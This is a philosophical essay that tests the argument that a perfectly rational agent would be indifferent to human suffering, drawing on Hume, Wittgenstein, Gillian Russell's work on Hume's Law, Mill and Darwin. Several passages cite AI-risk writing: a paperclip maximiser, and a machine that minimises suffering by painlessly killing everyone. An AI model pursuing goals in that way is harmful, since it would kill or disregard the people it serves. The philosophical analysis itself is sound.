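# Is Reason Indifferent to Human Suffering?

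## What does the argument say?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person could reason without error and still not care that other people suffer. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2015), the modern debate about how beliefs relate to values centres largely on two eighteenth-century thinkers. David Hume held that reason serves a person's desires and cannot criticise them, while Immanuel Kant held that reason by itself places moral requirements on anyone who has it.

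A simpler answer heard outside philosophy is that caring about suffering is something feelings add. On this view, a mind that ran on logic alone would not care, because logic reflects the way the world is and the world is indifferent to everybody. Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, traces the idea of an indifferent universe from Thomas Carlyle, one of whose characters compares the universe to a dead steam engine, through Bertrand Russell to Carl Sagan and Richard Dawkins. He remarks that this idea shocked the Victorians but is now a cliché fit for a jaded anti-hero.

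Written out in steps, the line of thought is:

1. Logic mirrors nature.
2. Nature is indifferent to human welfare.
3. So logic is indifferent to human welfare.
4. Logic alone guides a perfectly rational agent.
5. So a perfectly rational agent is indifferent to human suffering.

This is a reconstruction of a common line of thought, not a quotation. Kahane's examples bear only on step 2, because his subject is the universe, not people who reason about it. In step 4, an agent is anything that acts on its own purposes, whether a person or a machine. Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so the premises that need defending are the claims about logic and nature, nature and welfare, and what guides a rational agent. Step 3 is about welfare, while step 5 is only about suffering. This narrowing seems harmless, since suffering is part of welfare, and it makes the conclusion easier to test, because severe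 pain should make a rational agent hesitate if anything does.

### A case, and the terms it needs

A man lies in a hospital bed with deep burns, and the morphine he needs is in a cupboard across the room. The only other person there is a visitor who knows all this, knows how to give the injection, and would lose nothing by giving it. Her reasoning is flawless in the sense that she never draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, never believes anything against the evidence, and never fails to take the right means to something she wants. She sits by the bed reading a novel and doesn't give him the injection.

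The visitor has already concluded from the man's face and his chart that he is in agony. This is theoretical reason, which is reasoning about what is true and ends in a belief. Practical reason is reasoning about what to do, and it ends in an intention or an action, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* records a dispute about this. On a narrow conception, even reasoning about action ends in a belief, such as "I ought to fetch the morphine", and whatever then moves the person to fetch it is not further reasoning. On broader conceptions, the reasoning includes forming the intention, or even the act itself. Both camps should agree that practical reason includes some capacity to change what a person intends.

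They can also agree that the visitor would be irrational if she judged that she ought to help but went on reading. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and usually count it as a failure of practical reason. The interesting case is a visitor who does not judge that she ought to help and takes no account of the man's pain when deciding what to do.

Her conduct might still be faultless by the standard of instrumental rationality, which is skill and consistency in choosing means to ends the agent already has. If she wanted the man's pain to stop and knew that only morphine would stop it, she would be inconsistent if she kept wanting this but left the cupboard shut. On a widely discussed reading of the principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, she could resolve the inconsistency either by giving him morphine or by no longer wanting his pain to stop. But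 she has no desire to stop his pain, so she is not being inconsistent.

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. People want morphine for its effects, so it is a means. The visitor could want the man's pain to end for its own sake, or only so that his groaning stops disturbing her while she reads her novel. One of the main disputes in this field is whether a final end can be contrary to reason. Instrumentalism is the view that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it as the default view in contemporary philosophy, though also a much-refuted one.

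The word "reason" can also mean either a normative reason or a motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is the consideration that does move the agent. Most people would say that the man's pain is a normative reason for the visitor to fetch the morphine, even while she sits still. If she does get up, her motivating reason may be his pain or the noise, and someone watching could not tell which from the act alone.

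The burned man is undergoing more than an unpleasant sensation. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) adopts the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea that suffering is a kind of experience that "we do not want to experience if we have any choice". On that account, suffering is a negative state that the sufferer cannot escape simply by wishing it away. The paper also distinguishes a person's own suffering from the suffering of others, which that person does not feel directly. The question of whether reason is indifferent to suffering arises from this difference, because the visitor might need an argument to want the burned man's pain to stop, though the man himself does not.

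Concern here means wanting others not to suffer, as an end in itself. It is narrower than morality, since an agent could follow moral rules without it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) imagines artificial agents that adopt Kant's principle of always treating reasoning beings as ends, and observes that they would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them but would not necessarily care how well people fared. An agent with concern could still be dangerous. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) suggests that a machine whose only final goal was to minimise human suffering would look for a painless way to kill everyone.

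Indifference is an agent's lack of any non-instrumental preference about whether others suffer. A visitor who fetches morphine for a man in pain only to get some quiet is therefore still indifferent. A sadist is not, since a sadist prefers that the man suffer. In *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, Lillehammer analyses indifference as a relation between a subject and an object, which can be more or less sensitive to the object's state. Indifference therefore requires a subject, which is easy to miss in everyday use of the word. The visitor would rather finish her chapter than not, but she ranks two outcomes equally if they differ only in the man's pain. The chair she sits on doesn't rank outcomes at all. It doesn't care about him, but only in the sense that, as Kahane points out, rocks and the number five don't care either.

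### The reasoner at the limit

The visitor is still human, and someone might suspect that any human so unmoved has something else wrong with her. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a purer case, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He added that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. His definition specifies the machine's intellectual abilities but not what it would want.

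Muehlhauser and Helm note that the more common word today is "superintelligence", and warn that its ordinary associations mislead people. People link intelligence with good traits such as honesty and modesty, partly because they feel warmly towards it, so they expect a more intelligent machine to be nicer. Researchers in the field use "intelligence" to mean only the ability to reach one's goals, whatever those are, in a wide variety of environments. A machine whose goal was to maximise the number of paperclips in existence would be very good at that, but its skill gives no reason to think it would listen to a moral argument for stopping. The general claim is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

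### Three readings of the conclusion

The sentence "A perfectly rational agent is indifferent to human suffering" has at least three meanings, so people can accept it for quite different reasons. Saying that reason permits an attitude means that an agent can hold it without any error of reasoning. Saying that reason demands it means that any agent who lacks it makes such an error.

The permission claim is that reason allows an agent to be indifferent to suffering. In the hospital room example, this means that the visitor who is reading, unmoved by the suffering, has made no mistake.

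The requirement claim is that reason requires indifference to suffering. If so, a visitor who put down her book because she wanted the man's pain to stop, for no further purpose, would be making an error, much like miscounting the ampoules.

The prediction claim is that a highly intelligent agent in the visitor's position would be indifferent. Whether it would be right to be indifferent is a separate question.

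Suppose first that reason has no bearing on final ends. Then the visitor makes no mistake, but neither does a nurse who rushes in wanting only to relieve the man's suffering. Similarly, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people like to dance and others detest it, and neither group need be mistaken. So the permission claim is true and the requirement claim is false.

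Suppose that wanting a stranger's pain to stop were an error. Every highly intelligent agent might still make it, just as clever people keep other habits they cannot justify. In that case, the requirement claim would be true but the prediction claim would be false.

The remaining combination, which people overlook most often, is that the prediction claim is true and the permission claim is false. Suppose that reason requires concern, so the visitor is making a mistake when she turns the page. She infers, weighs evidence and finds means flawlessly, but if practical reason requires something more, she can lack it and still have those abilities. If every highly intelligent agent lacked it too, they would all be indifferent, and irrational for being so.

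This last combination depends on the difference between high intelligence and perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent meets every demand of reason by definition, so if concern is one of those demands, the agent has concern. Step 5 is about perfect rationality. Concluding from it that a very clever person or machine would be heartless requires a further step from rationality to intelligence, which the argument does not include.

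If reason requires indifference, it must also permit it, unless reason can make contradictory demands. Refuting the claim that reason permits indifference would therefore also refute the claim that reason requires it. But showing only that reason does not require indifference leaves open whether reason requires concern or leaves the matter to each agent.

Warnings about advanced machines rely on the prediction claim, or something close to it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, finds that nearly all informed accounts dismiss the malevolent robots of film and locate the danger in indifference instead. This is weaker than the full prediction claim, since a danger can be serious without being certain, and it leaves open whether an indifferent machine would be reasoning badly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* addresses the opposite prediction,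 that any highly intelligent agent would also be moral. It argues that confidence in this prediction makes sense only for someone who accepts three separate premises, among them that moral claims can be true or false and that reason can discover which they are. Doubt about any one of the three removes the assurance that such an agent would be moral, but does not establish that it would be indifferent to suffering. An agent may come to care about suffering in some way other than by discovering moral truths, as most people presumably do.

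### Two places to press

The word "indifferent" appears to change its meaning between steps 2 and 5. In step 2 it can only mean the absence of a preference, as with the chair. In step 5 it describes an agent that ranks outcomes and gives other people's pain no weight in the ranking. If the change is real, the conclusion does not follow. The same pattern of argument would show that because nature has no interest in chess, logic has none, and so a perfectly rational agent has none, yet it seems possible to be perfectly rational and interested in chess. A defender could reply that perhaps step 5 also needs only an absence, because if a mind contains only logic, and logic contains no preference about suffering, then the mind contains none either.

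That reply depends entirely on step 4, but logic alone does not seem to give an agent anything to do. Instrumental rationality works on ends the agent already has, and step 4 leaves out where those ends come from. A visitor with logic but no ends would not sit reading while the man groaned, because she would have no reason to turn the page. If she does have ends, nothing in the five steps settles whether relief for the burned man is among them. A Kantian would answer that practical reason can supply ends, or at least restrict them. But then "logic" in step 4 must include much more than the rules for drawing one statement from others, and it is no longer clear that this is the same logic that mirrors nature in step 1.

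## Does logic mirror nature, and is it therefore neutral about welfare?

Some serious philosophers have held that logic mirrors nature. In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), Bertrand Russell argued that logicians should no more admit unicorns than zoologists should, because logic is as much about the real world as zoology is, though only about its most abstract and general features. On this view, logicians discover what is true of horses, numbers and hospital beds alike, for instance that nothing both has a property and lacks it.

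Ludwig Wittgenstein (1922) came closer to the mirror metaphor in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. He wrote that logic is "not a theory but a reflexion of the world", and that its propositions present the world's scaffolding. He thought of sentences as pictures, which can represent a situation, truly or falsely, only if they share a form with it, roughly as a floor plan must share some spatial relations with the flat. He used "logical form" for what every possible picture must share with reality. A tautology, such as "the cupboard is locked or it isn't", is true however things turn out, so nobody learns anything about the cupboard from it. But these words yield a tautology only because of how they fit together, and Wittgenstein held that this reveals formal properties of the world as well as of language.

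The view still has supporters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Gila Sher holds that the principles of logic rest on "formal laws", and therefore on reality. The best reason to believe something like this is that logic works. An engineer who reasons validly from true premises about a bridge always reaches true conclusions about it, which would be a strange coincidence if logic had nothing to do with reality.

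### What the mirror leaves out

Even if Wittgenstein was right that logic mirrors the world, it does not reflect any particular thing in it. He held that the propositions of logic say nothing, and that we cannot state within logic that the world contains one thing and not another. He applied this to Russell's axiom of reducibility, a technical principle that Russell had counted as part of logic. Wittgenstein could imagine a world in which the axiom failed, and he concluded that logic has nothing to do with whether the actual world is like that.

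Whether anything in nature favours human beings depends on what the world happens to contain, and we can easily imagine a kinder universe. By Wittgenstein's own test, then, logic does not reflect nature's indifference to human welfare. We therefore cannot infer from that indifference that logic is indifferent too, and the first step of the argument, in its best-known version, does not establish the third.

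Wittgenstein's remarks about value help the argument less than they first appear to. He wrote that in the world everything is as it is and happens as it does happen, and that "in it there is no value". If there is any value, it must lie outside the world. From this he inferred that there can be no ethical propositions. "The burned man's agony does not matter" is an ethical proposition just as much as "someone should help him", so on his view nobody can state either. He also warned, a few lines before the end of the *Tractatus*, that anyone who understood him would come to see his propositions as senseless, which makes the book an awkward source for a premise.

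Other philosophers deny that logic reflects anything. Hattiangadi, in *Is Logic Normative?*, quotes Rudolf Carnap's remark that "in logic there are no morals", meaning that people are free to build whatever logic they like as long as they state its rules clearly. A. J. Ayer thought that logical laws set rules for using words, so someone who rejects one has only adopted a different usage. Such a conventionalist can explain the engineer's success without claiming that logic mirrors nature, because the rules for "if" and "and" already determine which sentences stay true together.

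If Carnap and Ayer were right, step 1 of the argument would be false. But their view gives little support to the idea that logic is neutral about welfare. A community could adopt a rule letting its members infer "someone ought to help him" directly from "he is in agony". On Carnap's view, this would be one more available system, with its rules clearly stated. If most systems contain no such rule, that is because of what logicians chose to put in them.

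A better explanation of the neutrality is that logic is topic-neutral, meaning that its laws hold whatever the subject. Consider the argument "All nurses on this ward carry keys; Ana is a nurse on this ward; so Ana carries keys." It remains valid if "nurses" becomes "hedgehogs" and "carry keys" becomes "are in pain", because its validity depends only on the word "all" and the pattern in which the terms repeat. The philosopher Charles Pigden concludes that no one can logically derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* calls this a hedgehog barrier. Trivial cases need an exception, such as adding "or hedgehogs can fly" to something already established.

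The claims that logic mirrors nature and that it is topic-neutral have different implications if the world is kind. If logic mirrored nature, then in a universe where a benevolent god ensured that no one suffered without a purpose, logic would favour human beings. The inhabitants could presumably prove things about kindness that no one can prove here. That seems absurd, because they would reason with "all" and "if" exactly as everyone else does. So logic would be neutral about welfare whether the universe was kind or cruel, and we can know this without knowing which kind ours is.

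Topic-neutrality also means that logic's neutrality about human welfare has no special significance, since logic is neutral about hedgehogs, rainfall and chess in the same way.

### Laws of truth and rules for thinking

People use "illogical" as a criticism, which suggests that logic includes instructions about thinking. If so, perhaps it also includes some about caring. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, distinguished laws that prescribe, such as moral and civil laws, which people can break, from laws of nature, which describe what happens and which nothing breaks. In a passage that Hattiangadi quotes, he likened the laws of logic to the laws of nature, calling them laws of truth. He then traced logic's instructions to these laws: "From the laws of truth there follow prescriptions about asserting, thinking, judging, inferring."

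A law of truth yields a prescription for thinking only when a norm is added. It is a law of truth that the cupboard is not both locked and unlocked, and this is a claim about the cupboard, not about anyone's thinking. If people ought to believe only what is true, then the visitor ought not to believe that the cupboard is both, but that "ought" comes from the principle about belief. Frege saw that this was not peculiar to logic. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, notes that Frege allowed any law about what is the case, including the laws of geometry and physics, to serve as a prescription to think in conformity with it. In the same way, the fact that morphine dulls pain yields a prescription to believe that it does. According to Hattiangadi, Gillian Russell concludes that logic is purely descriptive and has consequences for how people ought to think only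 in combination with some other norm, such as a norm of believing truths.

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, doubted that the connection is even this simple. In a slightly different version of the hospital case, the visitor believes the man's chart, which records a full dose of morphine ten minutes ago. She also believes that if he had that dose then, he is no longer in severe pain. Together these beliefs entail that he is no longer in severe pain. But he is groaning and gripping the bed rail.

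She would be foolish to conclude that he must be comfortable. She should instead doubt the chart, or doubt that one dose is enough for burns like his. In general, someone who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" may have to accept *q* or give up one of those beliefs. Logic establishes that *p*, the conditional and the denial of *q* can't all be true. It does not determine which of the three should go, because that depends on the evidence. Harman's diagnosis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that philosophers had conflated deductive logic, which is about relations between propositions, with the theory of reasoning, which is about how people should change their minds.

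The most obvious rule connecting the two, that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, fails in the chart case and in others. Every proposition entails itself, so, as John Broome pointed out, the rule implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe. It would also require a man who believes he is wearing blue socks to believe that either he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and to keep adding such disjunctions forever. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

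Philosophers have replied by looking for a better rule, called a bridge principle, that leads from a fact about what entails what to a norm about what to believe. John MacFarlane classified the candidates by three choices, which together give eighteen principles. The norm can concern what someone ought to believe, may believe or has some reason to believe. It can require believing the conclusion, or only not disbelieving it. And it can apply to the conclusion alone, to premises and conclusion separately, or to the whole combination of attitudes.

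The last of these choices deals with the chart. Compare these two rules:

- If the visitor believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion.
- The visitor ought not to be in the state of believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.

The upper rule would push her towards believing that the man is comfortable. She can satisfy the lower rule by no longer trusting the chart, as a sensible person would.

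The preface paradox is still a problem for the lower rule. Someone who has checked every claim in her long book has good grounds to believe each of them. But she also has good grounds to believe that at least one is false, because long books nearly always contain a mistake. These beliefs are inconsistent, yet it is hard to say which she should drop. MacFarlane accepts that she faces two norms and can't satisfy both. Others weaken "ought" to "has a reason", which other reasons can outweigh.

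Hartry Field instead applies the norm to degrees of belief. If *cr* stands for a person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and premises A₁ to Aₙ entail C, then her confidence ought to satisfy

*cr*(C) ≥ *cr*(A₁) + … + *cr*(Aₙ) − (*n* − 1).

With two premises, each held at 0.9, confidence in the conclusion should be at least 0.8. With a hundred claims, each held at 0.99, the minimum falls to zero, so the author can be nearly sure of every claim and still doubt the book as a whole. By the same formula, if the man's groaning leaves the visitor only 0.2 confident that he is out of severe pain, her confidence in the chart and in the conditional can't add up to more than 1.2, so she can't be almost certain of both.

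Philosophers disagree about whether any of these principles belongs to logic itself. Hattiangadi argues that none is true simply by virtue of what "valid" means. Harman understands validity and accepts the argument from "P" to "P or Q", but denies that anyone who believes P ought to believe every such disjunction. Niko Kolodny doubts that there are any norms of pure consistency. He thinks it is wrong to believe both a claim and its denial because the evidence fails to support at least one of them. Steinberger is more sympathetic to norms of logic, but thinks the parties often talk past one another. Such a norm could be advice to a reasoner, a standard for assessing her beliefs, or a basis for blaming her, and a principle can be a good standard but useless as advice.

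The outcome of this dispute makes less difference to the visitor than it may seem. Each of these principles, even the strictest, ends in a norm about belief, disbelief or confidence, so it regulates only what she thinks. Such a norm can still matter to the man in the bed, because it forbids her to convince herself that he is comfortable when everything she can see suggests otherwise. But she satisfies it once she accepts that he is in agony. Bridge principles of this kind don't specify whose suffering she should want to stop, nor do they permit her to discount his.

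### From "is" to "ought"

Perhaps she could get further by using logic to derive what to do from the facts of his condition. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained about writers who seem to do this. They begin with claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or "ought not". He said the change is easy to miss but important, because the new word "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and the writer must explain how it can follow from claims that are entirely different. This point about inference is separate from Hume's claim that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

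Later philosophers turned the complaint into a law, that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. In 1960 Arthur Prior produced what looked like a refutation, using nothing but elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, his review of Gillian Russell's book of that title, presents it with this sentence:

*Either tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.*

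Suppose this sentence is normative. It follows from "Tea-drinking is common in England", because any statement entails a disjunction of itself with another statement. A plain fact about tea would then entail a normative conclusion.

Suppose it isn't normative. Then we can add another non-normative premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and the two premises together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly normative. (The new premise is false, but an argument can be valid with false premises.) So whichever answer a defender of Hume's Law gives, some descriptive premises seem to entail an "ought".

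Pigden's own reply, from 1989, was that the "ought" contributes nothing to the argument from tea to the disjunction, which would be just as valid if "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" were replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The "ought" does contribute to the argument for the shooting, but there it was already in the premises. The weakness of this reply is that it treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Many logicians study "ought" as a logical word like "all", with its own laws, and Pigden had to deny that what they study is really logic.

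Gillian Russell's proof allows for such laws. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, some of which count as "superb", meaning that things there are as they ought to be. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in every superb world, and "It may be that A" is true if A holds in at least one. What she calls an S-shift changes which worlds count as superb but leaves the facts in each world the same. "The man is in agony" stays true through any S-shift, while "the visitor ought to relieve him" may become false. Russell defines a sentence as normative if it is true in some model and false in an S-shift of that model.

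The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that no S-shift can make the premises false, and that some model in which they are true has an S-shift in which the conclusion is false. In the shifted model, the premises are still true and the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail the conclusion. Descriptive premises therefore never entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model of the premises.

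Both of Prior's arguments now have an answer. The tea sentence is normative, because if tea-drinking were rare, its truth would depend on the standards. But when tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever the standards are, so the argument from tea falls under the "unless". The argument to the shooting derives an "ought" from an "ought", because its premises taken together are already normative. Both could be true under one set of standards, but a shift to worlds with unshot New Zealanders would make the disjunction false.

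The exception also covers a more serious case from George Mavrodes. Many philosophers think that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. If so, "the visitor cannot give the injection" entails that it is false that she ought to give it, and a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion. Russell accepts that the argument is valid in her system, because if the visitor gives the injection in no possible world, she gives it in no superb world, whichever worlds count as superb.

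The exception covers every case in which descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. Such premises stay true through every S-shift, so the conclusion does too, and the "unless" applies. The theorem therefore can't show in advance that no "ought" follows from a given set of facts. It is useful as a test and an explanation. An "ought" follows from the facts only if, given those facts, it would hold under any standards. Mavrodes's conclusion passes this test, but most interesting moral claims don't.

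Pigden points out that Hume's Law cannot prove more than this, though people often take it to show, for instance, that moral claims are mere expressions of feeling. Russell proves that similar barriers stop us from deducing claims about everything from claims about particular things, or claims about the future from claims about the past. We can't deduce next year's weather from last year's, but nobody concludes that statements about next year's weather are neither true nor false. The theorem also doesn't show that moral facts are independent of other facts. Agony like the burned man's may *necessarily* give others a reason to relieve it. "If someone is in agony, others have a reason to relieve it" would then be a necessary truth but not a truth of logic, so nobody could prove it from the meanings of "if" and "all".

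### Neutral in both directions

We can apply the test to the burned man by fixing the facts: he is in agony, the morphine is in the cupboard, the visitor can give it to him, and she would lose nothing by doing so. We then take a model with some worlds in which she gives the injection and others in which she keeps reading.

Suppose a woman is reading and could relieve a man who is in agony. If the standards make the superb worlds exactly those in which she relieves him, then she ought to relieve him. If the standards change so that the superb worlds are exactly those in which she keeps reading, it is no longer true that she ought to. The facts about his pain are the same in both models, so "he is in agony" does not entail "relieve him", which is consistent with Hume's Law.

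The argument also works in reverse. With the superb worlds as they are after the shift, the visitor may leave him in pain. If they are shifted back, she may not, although the facts are the same. So "he is in agony" does not entail that she may leave him as he is. Nor does it entail that his agony doesn't matter, because that is also a claim about what counts in favour of what, and its truth varies with the standards while the agony stays the same. Russell proves the general point. On her definition, the denial of a normative sentence is always normative, so "it is not the case that she ought to help" needs a normative premise as much as "she ought to help" does.

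"It does not follow that she ought to help him" does not imply "it follows that it's not the case that she ought to help him". The two are easy to confuse because they differ only in where the "not" goes. The laws of logic don't entail that the cupboard is locked, but nobody would conclude from this that it's unlocked.

One objection is that the word "agony" isn't neutral. Perhaps people who call something agony partly mean that it is bad, in which case "he is in agony" does entail something about value. That may be so, but then the premise was evaluative from the start, and a more clinical description of his burns, his groans and his wish for the pain to stop would still entail nothing about value. If the objection succeeds, it also counts in favour of the man, because nobody thinks that "agony" means something that doesn't matter.

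The other objection is that permission is the default. Many legal systems let citizens do whatever the law does not forbid. Likewise, the objector says, if logic doesn't require the visitor to help, she is free to read her novel. She can indeed believe every fact about the man, draw every valid inference from those facts, and sit still without contradicting herself. But a nurse who runs for the morphine doesn't contradict herself either, and neither does someone who enters the room to make the pain worse. In this sense logic permits everything anyone could do, so its permission is no defence of reading on. The legal principle can grant a liberty because it is itself a rule about what people may do, and the laws of logic include no such rule.

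The objector therefore needs a premise such as "people may do whatever logic does not forbid". This is as normative as "people ought to relieve agony when they lose nothing by doing so", and though it may be true, it needs its own defence. Without such a premise, the objector infers that the man's pain doesn't matter from the neutrality of logic alone. That derives a value judgement from a description, which is the inference Hume complained about.

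## Is nature indifferent to human welfare, and what would follow?

Logic is neutral about welfare whether the universe is kind or cruel, so step 2 of the argument can't support step 3. But someone could leave logic out and argue directly that nature doesn't care about the burned man, so a clear-sighted visitor needn't care either. Whether this argument works depends on what people mean by calling nature indifferent.

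### The case for indifference

The classic argument is in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hume on Religion*). In Part XI, a sceptic called Philo asks what anyone could infer about the moral character of the world's first causes from observing the world. The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2008) sets out his argument in *Hume's Version of the Problem of Evil in Part XI*. Philo considers four hypotheses: the causes are perfectly good, perfectly evil, some good and some evil, or neither good nor evil. He rejects the first two because a perfectly good or perfectly evil cause would poorly explain a world that mixes good with bad. He rejects the third because he would expect the world's laws to be less regular if good and evil powers were fighting over it. He concludes that the source of things cares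 no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

Philo is looking for the best explanation, but his list omits one that another character, Cleanthes, has just suggested, a creator who is benevolent but limited in power. Philo grants that such a being may be consistent with what we see, but says nobody could infer it from the evidence.

His fourth hypothesis also covers both a first cause that is a mind, knows about human pain and has no preference about it, and a first cause that is not a mind at all. Only a mind could be indifferent in the way the visitor is. The philosopher Paul Draper, who named this "the hypothesis of indifference", defined it as the claim that no nonhuman person's benevolence or malevolence explains the condition of sentient beings on earth, which would be true if there were no such persons.

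Charles Darwin gave a famous example of nature's cruelty in a letter to the botanist Asa Gray of 22 May 1860. He thought there was "too much misery in the world", and he couldn't believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created the Ichneumonidae, wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. But he was also not content to conclude that the universe, and especially human nature, came from brute force alone. He was inclined to think that the laws of nature were designed and the details, good or bad, left to chance, though this did not satisfy him at all. Six weeks later he wrote to Gray that he still could not believe that "blind, brute force" explained everything from electricity to humanity's loftiest ideas. On the view he leaned towards, lightning kills good and bad people alike, but a creator may have intended the laws behind it. So even if an event happens without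 regard to anyone's welfare, that doesn't show that its ultimate source is indifferent.

In *River Out of Eden* (1995), Richard Dawkins asked what a designer of living things would have to be trying to maximise. Cheetahs seem built to catch gazelles, and gazelles to escape cheetahs, which would be strange if the aim were the welfare of either. It makes sense if only the copying of genes counts, because a gene that helps an animal leave descendants will spread even if it makes the animal suffer. Dawkins concluded that the universe looks just as we should expect if there were, at bottom, nothing but "blind, pitiless indifference".

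John Stuart Mill was angrier in *On Nature* (1874). He wrote that nearly everything for which people hang or imprison each other is among "nature's every-day performances". He described nature starving people, freezing them and crushing them with stones, and noted that a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million. He accused nature of "callous indifference", but he also thought it silly to expect ordinary human morality from it. Mill says that a man who kept throwing stones while someone walked past, and killed him, would deserve a murder conviction even if he pleaded that gravity doesn't stop for passers-by either. A rockfall that killed the same person would not be guilty of murder because, unlike the man, it could not have cared who was below.

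### Views on which nature is not indifferent

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that a divine reason runs through the cosmos and arranges it for the best. They would therefore reject step 2. But they would accept something close to step 1, because they thought human reason was a fragment of the reason that governs the world, and they concluded that a wise person lives in agreement with nature. If they were right, the argument would support the opposite conclusion, that a perfectly rational agent would share in nature's providence.

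This would help the burned man less than one might hope. The Stoics thought that only vice is truly bad, so they would not call his agony an evil, though they would agree that he has good reason to avoid it. Seneca wrote that the wise person will relieve another's tears without adding his own. A Stoic visitor would presumably fetch the morphine calmly, because it was the fitting thing to do.

The Epicureans, rivals of the Stoics, taught that the world arose from atoms moving in a void and that the gods took no interest in it. Yet unlike the Stoics, they counted pain as an evil, and they made freedom from it central to the good life, although they started from each person's own pain. Mill notes that both schools felt bound to show that their maxims were dictates of nature.

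In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot developed an idea of Aristotle's, arguing that living things are good or defective by the standard of their own kind. Her theory does not depend on the character of the universe as a whole. An oak needs deep roots, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective. Human beings depend on one another's help, so a person who is never moved to act by other people's need is defective too, and Foot counted this as a defect of practical reason. She could therefore grant step 2 and reject step 4, since good human reasoning about what to do would include more than logic.

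One problem with Foot's standard is that it changes with the species. One of Darwin's wasps is a good wasp if it lays its eggs in a living caterpillar, and a rational being of another kind might be a perfect specimen yet have no concern for people at all. Critics also ask why kindness, and not cruelty, should count as healthy in humans when both are common. Foot would answer that the standard is what humans need to live well, not what is common or what natural selection favours. But "living well" may already be an ethical idea, in which case the theory gets its ethics from that idea and not from biology.

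In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the idea that there is purpose in the cosmos itself. He argued that physics and natural selection, as scientists now understand them, can't explain why there are conscious beings able to reason and recognise value. He suggested that there may be teleological laws, which would make life and mind more likely than the familiar laws do, without anyone intending the result. Many reviewers thought he had underestimated what ordinary biology can explain.

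Some physical constants seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life. In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Philip Goff takes this as evidence that something in reality favours valuable outcomes, because the constants would then be much less surprising than if they were set by chance. The main rival explanation is that there are so many universes that some were bound to have suitable constants. Goff thinks suffering counts heavily against an all-powerful, loving God, and he considers alternatives, including a designer with limited powers and a conscious universe that has aims.

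Even if Nagel is right, step 2 could be true. A law that makes minds likely doesn't have to make comfortable minds likely, and his universe could produce creatures that recognize agony is bad and suffer it anyway. Goff's conscious universe would make more difference, because it could care or fail to care. If it failed to care, "indifferent" would mean the same in step 2 as in step 5. But the universe would then be one more agent, and the visitor would still need a reason to copy it.

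### From nature to the reasoner

Mill distinguished two main senses of the word "nature". The wide sense covers everything that exists or happens, including human will and intelligence. A ship floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree, and the shipbuilder's plans are also part of nature. The narrow sense covers only what happens without deliberate human action.

In the wide sense, nature includes people who care, such as nurses and the burned man's sister, who has been phoning the ward every hour. It is therefore false that nothing in nature cares. Nature as a whole probably doesn't care, but it doesn't follow that its parts don't. That inference is the fallacy of division, like concluding that the people in a hospital have no pulse because the hospital has none. In the narrow sense, gales and bacteria don't care, though some animals feed and defend their young. But the narrow sense excludes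 deliberate human choices, including the visitor's decision about the morphine.

Some properties do pass from a whole to its parts. If the hospital is in Leeds, so is every ward. A defender of the argument would have to show that lack of concern passes from whole to part in the same way. They might argue that people don't really care about anything, because people are made of atoms and no atom cares about anything. But no atom is in agony, so the same reasoning would show that the burned man isn't in agony.

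The defender may instead mean that a rational mind takes on nature's character by describing it accurately. But people can describe a thing accurately without coming to resemble it, as a pathologist does with a tumour. A full account of the ward would also include the man's pain, his sister's calls and the visitor's novel, so a mind that described nature accurately would describe both suffering and concern. That doesn't show that the mind itself would care, since describing the sister's love is not the same as loving. It only shows that a mind's accurate description of nature is no reason to think the mind would be indifferent.

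### Nature as an example

The argument "Nature does not care, so we should not" also needs the premise that people ought to be like nature, which needs its own defence. Mill argued that this premise fails in both senses of the word "nature". In the wide sense, nobody can disobey nature's laws. Eating food, swallowing poison and falling off a narrow bridge all follow them. The visitor conforms to nature whether she gives the injection or turns the page, so she can't use the premise to choose between them.

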